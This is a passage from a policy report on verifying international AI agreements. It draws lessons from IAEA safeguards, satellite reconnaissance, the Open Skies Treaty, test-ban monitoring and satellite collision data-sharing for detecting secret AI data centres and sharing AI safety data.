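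Syria's atomic energy agency, for example, bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can block radiation. It told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the purpose listed in the shipping papers was acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building in 2007 that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor.

Comparing sources matters because secret sites are rare. Suppose a country has 2,000 large industrial sites, one of which is a secret weapons plant. An indicator such as unusual electricity use flags the real plant 90% of the time, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. That means about 100 false alarms, so any one flagged site has less than a 1% chance of being the plant. If a second, unrelated indicator with the same accuracy also flags the site, the chance rises to 14%, and with a third it reaches about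 75%. But requiring all three indicators would miss the real plant 27% of the time, so the agency has to accept some false alarms and needs enough access to investigate them.

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses in these evaluations and looked for an AI equivalent of each, both for developing models and for the computing behind them. She judged how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it needed several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to carry it out, and how soon it could start. She discussed three in detail.

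| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of news, papers, company announcements and other open sources | Public database on models, companies and hardware | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state must declare | Developers publish more about incidents, outside audits and safety tests | Medium | Companies already publish some of this but would have to agree to more |
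| Itemised list of nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low | It needs a central body with the power to demand it |

The agency's database takes little staff time to run. Software collects new items twice a day and labels them by country, facility and likely importance, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the results. An AI version could build on the data that Epoch AI already publishes on large models and data centres.

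These ratings measure how easily somebody could introduce a tool today, not how much cheating it would expose. A public database would mostly contain what companies and governments had chosen to reveal or failed to keep secret. The hardware list has a low rating because no authority exists to collect it, but an AI agreement would presumably create one. Negotiators could then adopt the hardware list first, even though it is Krawec's least feasible example, and use the database to look for gaps in it.

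### How good is the record?

Baker reviewed how often nuclear verification had missed a serious violation. The strongest widely used system in each area had no known major failure: safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections under the later missile treaties, and the sensor network for nuclear tests. Their weaker predecessors did worse. Safeguards without the protocol missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and suspicious purchases by South Korea.

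Baker also found no case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. The accounting may have deterred diversion, but several governments built secret facilities instead. If inspectors become good at checking declared data centres, a determined violator has more reason to avoid them.

There are few cases by which to judge the strongest systems. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that appeared to pursue nuclear weapons while applying the Additional Protocol, and the agency did detect undeclared work there. The test-ban network has a better record, since its sensors detected all six nuclear explosions that North Korea announced. Even that record leaves a lot of room for doubt, because a network that missed 39% of such explosions would still have a 5% chance of detecting six in a row.

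Nobody can count undetected violations, because a successful secret programme produces the same clean reports as an honest country. Before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, South Africa built seven nuclear devices and secretly dismantled them by 1991. It declared them only in 1993, according to the Swedish-based peace research institute SIPRI (2023). If its government had kept quiet, the public might still not know how many devices there had been.

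Baker gives two reasons to think that few such secrets remain. A bomb brings deterrence and prestige only if others know about it, so governments that build one usually reveal it. New leaders also sometimes expose what their predecessors did. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a government could use a powerful model for years to find weaknesses in foreign computer systems or speed up its weapons research, and would gain nothing by announcing it.

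### Looking for a secret data centre

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

Sales records are the natural place to start looking for a secret data centre, because its chips must come from somewhere. Iraq extracted some of its uranium from its own phosphate rock while making fertiliser, but advanced chips have no such natural source. Nvidia and its distributors know who first bought their products but often know much less about later owners. American attempts to keep advanced chips out of China show that chips can quickly become hard to trace.

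Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into the country during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If each ran at the speed of an H100, 140,000 chips could carry out almost five 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, though the chips probably went to many different buyers. Even researchers who had studied the trade could not estimate the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of ten.

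Criminal cases show a small part of this trade. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which would take almost a year and a half to complete the same run. The same day, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. Smuggling cases depend on what one government forbids at the time, so they are a poor substitute for a register that both sides keep.

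Even complete trade records would not show what a buyer was doing. From 2002 the IAEA could review every contract to export goods to Iraq, and it combined this information with what it knew of secret purchases. Baute writes that this was still far from enough to determine what was happening inside the country. A missing shipment of chips would justify an inspection, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had used the chips for a forbidden run.

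Electricity is harder to do without. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 including its share of the power for the server and cooling. The 29,000 chips in the standard example would therefore use about 40 megawatts, as much as 33,000 average American homes. A load that size needs a large grid connection or a power station, and engineers have to plan for it. As at Tarmiya, inspectors could ask whether the supply fits the site's stated purpose. Many factories and ordinary data centres use as much electricity, so the figure would only narrow the search.

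This clue will also become less useful if training methods keep improving. The 160 chips that might do the same job in five years would need about 0.2 megawatts, comparable to a supermarket. Trying to find every building that uses that much electricity would be hopeless.

People can reveal activity that instruments do not detect. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA inspected Iran's secret nuclear programme after Iranian whistleblowers exposed it. When Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country in 1995, Iraq hurried to hand over documents before he could reveal their contents.

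The law protects some whistleblowers at AI companies. California's 2025 frontier AI law forbids large developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and the EU opened a channel for tips about breaches of its AI Act that November. Both are meant for companies that break domestic rules. Someone who told an international body about their own government's secret project might be prosecuted for espionage. Israel imprisoned the nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he described the country's weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986. An AI agreement could require members to protect such reports, but a government already violating the agreement would be unlikely to keep that promise.

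Environmental sampling has no counterpart in AI, because training a model leaves no particles for inspectors to collect. At Varamin, particles gave inspectors evidence of work that had ended 17 years earlier. After the same delay, AI inspectors would probably find newer chips or an empty building. They would have to detect a secret training run while the chips were still drawing power, or find someone who had kept the records.

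## Watching from satellites and other distant sensors

A state can use satellites to see what a rival is building without anyone's permission. The United States and the Soviet Union were photographing each other this way by 1962, and in 1972 they made the practice part of their agreements.

### Spying by agreement

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I interim agreement, which froze their numbers of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Both contain almost identical promises, set out in Article XII of the ABM Treaty (copy at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Each side would use its own "national technical means of verification", would not interfere with the other's, and would not deliberately hide things from them. The agreements never defined the term, which refers to a state's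 own satellites and other remote sensors. The US government did not publicly admit until 1978 that it photographed other countries from space.

Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent for accepting monitoring by satellites and other distant sensors and banning interference with it. The Soviet Union had earlier objected to being watched from above. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries let each other's reconnaissance aircraft fly overhead, but the Soviet Union refused because it expected extensive spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. In 1960 it shot down an American spy plane.

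By 1972, however, satellites had already revealed whatever they could of each side's secrets. The agreements exposed almost nothing new, so they largely avoided the trade-off that makes inspectors hard to accept. Each side also had its own satellites to protect, so it had a reason to keep its promise not to interfere with the other's.

Satellites were good at counting large things that took a long time to build, such as silos, submarines and radars the size of office blocks. They could not count spare missiles in a warehouse or the warheads inside a missile.

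Satellites were also poor at showing what a building was for. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. Nobody disputed where the radar stood, but Moscow admitted only in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

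The interim agreement's ban on concealment did not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices" (reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. Critics soon complained about what this exception allowed. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, written before the second SALT treaty, cited signs that the Soviet Union was developing ways to hamper American monitoring.

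One such dispute concerned telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. American listening posts picked up the signals, and the Soviet Union began to encrypt them. START I largely ended this in 1991 by banning encryption in most tests and making the two sides exchange recordings. It also let each side ask the other to bring mobile launchers out into the open so that satellites could count them. The United States cut up the B-52 bombers it scrapped and left the pieces in the Arizona desert for Russian satellites to see.

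### Open Skies

Under these arrangements each state kept its own pictures. A government that accused another of cheating could refuse to show its evidence, and countries without satellites had to take its word. The Open Skies Treaty, which 27 states originally signed, gave them another source of images.

Members could fly unarmed observation aircraft over any part of one another's territory, and the host could not declare any site off limits. The visitors gave at least 72 hours' notice before they arrived and a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off, so the host had time to move tanks under cover but not to hide an airfield. The host could ask for changes to the flight plan only for reasons of safety or logistics.

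The treaty also limited what the aircraft could record. Under the *Treaty on Open Skies*, as published by Likumi.lv, objects had to be at least 30 cm apart for ordinary cameras to distinguish them, 50 cm for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. The sensors had to be commercially available to members, and inspectors certified each aircraft before it could fly. The sensors stayed behind covers on the way to and from the observation route, and nobody could open the covers from inside the plane. The treaty banned equipment for intercepting radio signals.

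Each state had to accept a yearly quota of flights over its territory, based loosely on its size, and could not make more flights than it accepted. The United States had a quota of 42, and Russia and Belarus shared another quota of 42. No other state had a quota above 12, according to Davis in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. No member could use more than half of another's quota, so the United States could fly over Russia and Belarus at most 21 times a year. In 2009 it flew over Russia 12 times. Members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019, or over 80 a year.

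After each flight, the host received a copy of everything the aircraft had recorded, and every other member could buy one. An accuser and the accused would therefore see the same pictures. American satellites could usually take better pictures, but most members had little or no access to satellites. In 2014, Ukraine invited extra flights to help monitor activity along its border with Russia.

Disputes over access, rather than poor cameras, caused the treaty to fail. From 2010 Russia banned flights near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and Georgia responded by banning Russian flights. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily militarised territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km. The United States restricted Russian flights over Hawaii in 2017. In 2018 the members could not agree on how to distribute the flight quotas, and no regular flights took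 place.

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. According to The Moscow Times (2021), Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia appeared to be using the images to choose targets in America and Europe for precision weapons. This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The complaint is odd, though, because the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), and Russia also had its own satellites.

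Russia then insisted that the remaining members should not pass their images to the United States, and left in December 2021. The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 members today. They can still fly over one another, but not over Russia, which most of them joined to watch. The smaller states lost the most, because the United States and Russia went back to relying on their satellites.

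### A satellite agency for everyone

France had proposed a more ambitious solution in 1978, when President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing asked the UN General Assembly to create an international satellite monitoring agency. The agency would help check compliance with treaties and monitor crises on behalf of all its members. A group of UN experts concluded in 1981 that the idea was technically feasible and legal under international law. The agency would start by interpreting pictures that governments gave it, then acquire its own ground stations, and eventually launch its own satellites. The experts expected it to cost less than 1% of what the world spent on arms.

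The United States and the Soviet Union opposed the agency, and the UN never set it up. They owned most of the reconnaissance satellites, so the agency would have depended on them for pictures in its first stage. By its last stage, it would have ended their advantage over other countries, including their ability to decide which violations the world heard about.

Commercial satellites have since provided some of what France wanted. In 1993 the IAEA had to rely on American images of North Korea, but it now has its own imagery analysts. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency routinely uses satellite images to plan inspections.

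### Listening for nuclear tests

The 1996 test-ban treaty succeeded in pooling sensors, which France had failed to do. It provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world, most of which are working, and 16 laboratories. Countries host the stations, but every station sends its data to a common centre in Vienna.

| Sensor | Planned stations | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations from underground explosions |
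| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound from explosions in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, gases |

Seismic stations do most of the work. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake happens when rock slips along a fault. The two produce different mixtures of waves, so seismologists can usually tell them apart if the signal is strong enough. For an explosion in hard rock, a common formula relates the magnitude m to the explosive power Y in kilotons:

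m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A nuclear test of 10 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 5.2. Setting it off in a large cavity could in theory weaken the signal by a factor of about 70, making it look like a test of 140 tonnes with a magnitude of 3.8. Analysts would then find it much harder to tell the test from an earthquake, because the world has more than 10,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above, and far more smaller ones.

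North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1 and probably an explosive power of less than a kiloton. More than 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded it, although the network was far from complete. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site. Only radioactive material can prove that an explosion was nuclear, because vibrations show only that something exploded. But the xenon does not always escape. The network detected the larger 2009 test at many more stations but found no xenon from it, and xenon from the 2013 test was not detected until more than seven weeks later, in Japan.

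The centre in Vienna sends raw data to any member that wants them, along with bulletins that give the time, place and size of each event. The treaty leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, so the network cannot settle a dispute by itself. States can run their own analysis of the data and add their own intelligence, which allows a small country to check a great power's accusation.

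In February 2026, for example, the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The organisation that runs the network said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart that day. Both were far weaker than an explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of explosive, the level above which the network can reliably recognise a test, and the organisation could not tell from these data what had caused them. The treaty allows inspections in such cases, but only once it is in force.

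The network detects nuclear explosions because they shake the ground, which no government can prevent. A training run produces no signal as distinctive. It gives off heat, but any other work on the same chips does too.

### Data centres from above

Researchers already track AI data centres from space without a treaty. Epoch AI runs a large public database that combines satellite images with building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30 to 79%. Epoch AI counts 96 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts. Even at the top of that range, the database would miss about a fifth of the world's capacity, although most owners are not trying to hide their data centres.

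Large AI data centres look different from warehouses because they have rows of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most useful of these, since almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that has to leave the building. Epoch AI counts the units, measures their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. It then calculates:

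IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the 212 megawatts implied by the water flow in a permit document.

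Not every estimate is this good. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but the researchers had adjusted the model to fit those cases. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. When they misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

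These errors are large compared with what a treaty might limit. If the estimate for a site is 100 megawatts, the true figure could easily be 140. The extra 40 megawatts could power a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s.

A Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia illustrates both what analysts can learn from images and when they need other evidence. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) report that its three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the north have very few cooling towers, so they probably do not house powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings elsewhere on the campus have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

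The images also gave clues about when these buildings began operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* records that builders began clearing the land in October 2023 and that the first building was running by June 2025. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured ghosts around the fans showed that they were turning. By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be in use.

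The researchers estimated that the three buildings held as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Much of this estimate came from sources other than images. They inferred the types of chip from estimates of Huawei's sales, and used a report that only about 76% of the racks in the area were occupied. Without that report, they would have overestimated the power by almost a third.

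Images can also help check companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but aerial photographs showed 35. After complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image in October showed 12.

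### What the pictures leave out

Finding an unknown site is much harder than studying a known one. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to the task, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI usually starts its searches with a news story, a permit or a rumour. It found several Amazon buildings in Mississippi after reading which county they were in, and recognised their design from a site in Indiana. At about $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price the federation gives, images of all of China would cost about $144 million, and someone would then have to search them. Free images are good enough to show newly cleared land, which would narrow the search.

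*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. The Huawei campus suggests that this is too pessimistic for large sites with visible cooling, but looking for cooling equipment would miss other sites. Amazon's standard data centre design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Smaller clusters can fit into ordinary commercial premises.

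Infrared sensors could help, because a busy data centre stays at a fairly steady temperature day and night. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can take thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Images that sharp can show which buildings are warm, but not why they are warm.

Pictures taken from above can't show which model the chips are training, or whether they are training one at all, and often can't show who is using them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a second data centre in Memphis that belongs to SpaceXAI and has four users, including Anthropic. It has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If all of that capacity were used for a single job, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days, and the site would look much the same from orbit before, during and after.

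### Terms for watching data centres

Wasil and colleagues suggest that banning interference and exchanging data, as in START, could make remote sensing of data centres more effective. Both governments will photograph each other's data centres anyway, so a ban on interference would be fairly easy to accept, as it was in 1972 for the same reason.

Concealment would be harder to define. Chips always sit under a roof, and a company may hide its cooling fans to reduce noise or use heat more efficiently. If negotiators copied the 1972 exception for current practices, Amazon could keep its standard design, and a Chinese company could adopt something similar before the treaty took effect. Negotiators could instead require large new data centres to keep their cooling equipment visible, or let the operator declare its capacity and give inspectors the plans.

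START's displays of mobile launchers suggest another rule. Each side could ask the other to shut down a declared building for one day, on a date the requesting side chose, and an infrared satellite could check whether the building cooled. This would confirm that the building had been using the power its owner declared, and that the owner could stop the work when asked. Shutdowns would be expensive because the owner would earn nothing from the idle chips, so negotiators would probably allow only a few requests a year.

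The two governments would also have to decide who owned the evidence. If each relied on its own satellites, a dispute over a suspicious site could last for years, as the one over Krasnoyarsk did. A shared archive of images, modelled on the test-ban network, would let other countries check an accusation and still leave each government to draw its own conclusions. An archive of commercially bought images would still depend partly on governments. In March 2025, at Washington's request, the American company Maxar (since renamed Vantor and now one of Epoch AI's suppliers) cut off Ukraine's access to images provided through a US government programme.

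Even with the same satellite images, China could learn more about a data centre in Texas than the United States could about one in Inner Mongolia. American local authorities often publish permits for generators, water and construction online, and Epoch AI uses them to correct what it infers from such images. It warns that these records vary widely between countries. The agreement could remove this imbalance by requiring both countries to exchange the documents.

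## Pooling satellite data for common use

Governments also use satellites to collect data that they give away, even to rivals and even when it has military uses.

### Weather

During the Second World War the combatants encrypted their weather reports, because forecasts could help an enemy plan bombing raids or landings. In peacetime this secrecy made everyone's forecasts worse, because weather crosses borders and forecasters need measurements from thousands of kilometres away. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed at the UN that all countries cooperate on weather prediction, and two years later the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, set up the World Weather Watch. It joined national weather stations and satellites into one network, with world centres in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne.

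Pictures from early weather satellites were easy to share because they showed storms but not aircraft or missiles. From the end of 1963, some American satellites broadcast their pictures directly, so anyone below with a fairly cheap receiver could pick them up.

Disputes over money later brought the exchange closer to collapse than military secrecy had. In the 1980s several governments told their weather services to earn income, and some services began to restrict data that competitors might resell. *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40* (Zillman, 2019) describes WMO as "on the verge of an international data war". Zillman was WMO's first vice-president when its members met in 1995. After weeks of talks, the members agreed to provide "essential" data free and without restrictions, but allowed each country to set conditions on "additional" data.

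The policy now in force, WMO (2021), keeps the two tiers. Members "shall" provide core data and "should" provide recommended data. The policy recognizes that governments may decide what to release, but states that "without reciprocity, international data exchange cannot be sustained". WMO monitors compliance but has no penalties. Many of the gaps in the data are due to poverty. In the early 2020s the poorest countries and small island states supplied less than a tenth of the basic observations WMO wanted from them, and an international fund now helps pay for their stations.

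### Pictures of the Earth

Pictures of the ground caused more argument, because they can reveal a country's mines, harvests and army bases. After the United States launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972, some governments wanted satellite operators to ask permission before photographing a country, or at least before sharing the pictures. In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted 15 non-binding principles that rejected this demand but let the photographed country obtain images of its own territory on the same terms as anyone else and at a reasonable cost. States should also share images that could help a country struck by a natural disaster. The principles cover natural resources, land use and the environment, so they don't apply to spy satellites.

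A right to buy images is of limited use if they are expensive. In the 1980s the United States handed Landsat sales to a private company, and the price of an image rose to about $4,400. The US Geological Survey later charged about $600, but never sold more than about 25,000 images in a year. In 2008 it began giving the whole archive away, and in 2009 users downloaded more than a million images. Free data also made new kinds of research possible. In 2013 a team led from the University of Maryland mapped the world's forest losses from about 650,000 Landsat images, which would have cost $390 million at $600 each.

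The European Union chose a similar policy for Copernicus, its Earth observation programme, though it can restrict data for security reasons. In 2015 the United States and the EU agreed to give each other's agencies better access to their data. According to NASA, they also agreed to calibrate their instruments against each other so users can combine the measurements.

The free images are fairly coarse. The smallest visible detail is about 30 metres across in most Landsat images and 10 metres in the best Copernicus ones. Sharper images come mainly from private companies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that only a few of its members have explicit rules on what these companies may release. Since 2020 the United States has based its restrictions partly on what foreign competitors can already do, which is sensible because withholding an image protects nobody if a rival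 company sells the same one.

The European and French space agencies launched the International Charter on Space and Major Disasters to provide satellite images in emergencies. It has operated since 2000 and does not cover wars. A civil protection agency can call a duty operator at any hour, and members with satellites in the right place supply images free of charge. The American, Chinese, Russian and Indian agencies all belong, and users have activated the charter more than 900 times. Members can cooperate easily because each request concerns one disaster in one place and no member has to open its archive.

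### The collision over Siberia

Data on satellite positions is a closer precedent for AI safety data than weather data or images, because many of its holders are commercial competitors or military rivals. On 10 February 2009, Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, hit Cosmos 2251, a defunct Russian military satellite, nearly 800 km above Siberia. It was the first known collision between satellites. By June 2012 the US military had catalogued 2,201 pieces of wreckage, according to *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009), a page on the orbital data website CelesTrak. Weeden's *2009 Iridium-Cosmos Collision Fact Sheet* (2010) notes that more than half of the Iridium fragments will stay in orbit for at least a century.

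Shepperd, who was working on Iridium's orbits on the day of the crash, explains in *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251* that the company and the US military each had half of the information needed to prevent it. Eight hours before the collision, Iridium had fired one of Iridium 33's thrusters twice, for three seconds each time, to raise its orbit by 8.3 metres. The military had precise orbits for both satellites but did not know about this manoeuvre, because Iridium had no channel for reporting it. Iridium knew its own plans but could see only the public version of the military's catalogue, where positions were off by a kilometre or two.

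CelesTrak used the public data to forecast close approaches. In its last report before the collision, it predicted that the satellites would miss each other by 584 metres, and ranked this only 152nd among the more than 11,000 close approaches it expected that week. About a thousand of those involved Iridium satellites. The military had also sent Iridium daily warnings in 2007, but Weeden writes that these stopped because there were so many and the data were so inaccurate.

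To produce a warning, analysts use radar and telescope measurements to estimate each object's orbit and the likely error. They project both orbits forward to the moment of closest approach and calculate the chance that the two objects will touch. If the error is the same in every direction and large compared with the objects, the chance is approximately:

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is their expected miss distance, and σ is the typical error in their relative position. The table sets R to 20 metres, which is about right for Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251.

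| Predicted miss | Chance of collision if the error is 1 km | Chance of collision if the error is 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 90 |
| 300 m | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 800 million |

Operators commonly act when the chance of a collision is above one in 10,000. With poor data, both encounters pass that threshold and look almost equally dangerous. Dodging uses fuel and can interrupt service, so an operator that receives hundreds of such warnings will start to ignore them. With good data, the operator can safely ignore the 300-metre miss and move its satellite to avoid the other.

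In 2011 Iridium and the military used archived data to find out what they could have known before the crash. For the day before it, the military's data alone gave a collision risk of practically zero. When Shepperd combined them with Iridium's measurements and planned manoeuvre, the risk was 3.3%, or 330 times the usual threshold. The result depended heavily on realistic estimates of error. With data from a day earlier, Iridium's raw error estimates gave a risk of one in 13 billion, while more cautious ones gave one in 800. Shepperd concludes that Iridium could have seen the danger with techniques available in 2009 and would then have cancelled the manoeuvre.

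### What operators share and what they keep back

After the collision, Iridium began sending the military its predicted orbits, including planned manoeuvres. The military compared them with its catalogue and reported anything that would come close. By the end of 2009 it was doing these checks for all nearly 1,000 active satellites.

Operators still did not receive the precise catalogue. Iridium at first agreed to accept data only on objects that would pass within a box around a satellite measuring 1 km by 1 km by 200 metres. By 2019 the box measured 25 km by 25 km by 2 km. The military also removed the exact times of its measurements, presumably because they could have shown what its sensors could see.

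Both sides could read the messages automatically because they used a standard format from a committee of space agencies, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Erwin reported that by the early 2020s US Space Command had signed 100 data-sharing agreements with commercial organisations and others with 26 countries.

The public catalogue leaves out many American spy satellites, but hobbyists track some of them. In 2007 French officials said their own radar had found 20 to 30 satellites missing from the catalogue, and hinted that they might publish the orbits unless the United States stopped publishing those of French military satellites. France could make this threat only because it could track the satellites independently. Amateurs sometimes add useful evidence too. A month after the 2009 collision, an observer in Ontario filmed double flashes from the wreck of Iridium 33,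 which suggested that at least two of its antennas had survived.

Some companies prefer to share data through a third party. In 2009 Inmarsat, SES and Intelsat, by then a private company, founded the Space Data Association. Members send their positions and planned manoeuvres to a data centre, which looks for close approaches and warns the companies concerned. Contracts restrict what anyone may do with the data. *Building a Sustainable Space Knowledge Commons* (Raymond, Shackelford and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the service is closed and reciprocal, so an operator has to contribute data before it can benefit. The paper also explains that many operators keep data to themselves, some because they have military secrets to protect and others because they fear that competitors will copy their technology or take the best orbits.

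SpaceX and Amazon, which compete to provide internet access from space, exchange positions and manoeuvre plans directly. Problems usually arise with other operators. Amazon's head of space safety estimated in 2025 that about 1,500 working satellites passed through the company's orbits, and that it had contact details for the operators of only half of them. When Amazon telephoned one Korean operator about a possible collision, the person who answered said they hadn't ordered anything from Amazon.

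More than 14,000 satellites were in orbit by 2026 (Tsyrulneva, 2026, *Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia*). SpaceX's Starlink satellites made over 355,000 manoeuvres in a year to avoid collisions (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). The company publishes its satellites' planned paths every hour. It says that in 2026 they encountered about 650 other satellites that could manoeuvre, and that only about half of the operators shared their paths (WFTV, 2026, *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions*). If half of all satellites shared their plans and encounters happened at random, both plans would be available in only a quarter of encounters.

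Sayers (2026) writes in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that Chinese and Russian organisations are especially secretive, but some American, European and Japanese ones also refuse to share data. A civilian American system meant to take over collision warnings from the military is still a pilot, with more than 70 satellite owners and operators. Jewett (2026), in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*, blames unreliable funding.

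A satellite operator with good data can also trade it for access to better data. SpaceX has agreed to give the military observations from its satellites in exchange for access to the precise catalogue that Iridium could not see in 2009 (EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026)). Companies that sell satellite tracking fear such a deal will hurt their business.

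### Warnings between Washington and Beijing

For years NASA contacted China about possible collisions through what Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, called "emails and dropboxes". NASA would ask the Chinese to keep their satellite on its course while NASA moved its own. Often nobody answered, and once the Chinese satellite moved anyway. In 2021 China complained to the UN that Starlink satellites had come dangerously close to its space station. The United States replied that China had never contacted it about the encounters and that the station had not been at risk.

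In October 2025 Drew announced that China's space agency had contacted NASA first. It had spotted a possible collision, asked NASA not to maneuver and offered to move its own satellite. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* and *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* both report this, but they rely on the same remark by Drew, so they count as one source. Drew was well placed to know, since he spoke publicly a day after the message arrived. Nobody yet knows whether the message marked a lasting change. China is launching large satellite networks and now has more to lose in a collision.

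American law makes such contacts harder. Since 2011 Congress has attached a condition called the Wolf Amendment to NASA's budget. It bars NASA from working bilaterally with the Chinese government or Chinese companies unless a law permits it or NASA certifies beforehand that the contact will not transfer sensitive technology. In 2021 NASA obtained clearance to exchange orbital data with China on their spacecraft around Mars. The amendment does not bind the US military, which offers collision warnings to operators everywhere.

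Chinese companies have the same practical problem as Amazon. Peng Zhang of GalaxySpace, which plans its own network, said that his company always knew whom to ask about radio frequencies but not whom to ask about satellite operations. The industry still had no list of names and telephone numbers more than 16 years after the Iridium collision, even though such a list would reveal almost nothing about anyone's technology.

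### Sharing AI safety data

Satellite operators share data because each gains from what the others provide. They also have common formats, can keep some secrets, and know that outsiders can check much of what they publish. AI companies meet some of these conditions. The nearest equivalent to the Space Data Association is the Frontier Model Forum, which leading American developers founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack or misuse them, and capabilities that could threaten public safety. Members benefit because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how candid the members are.

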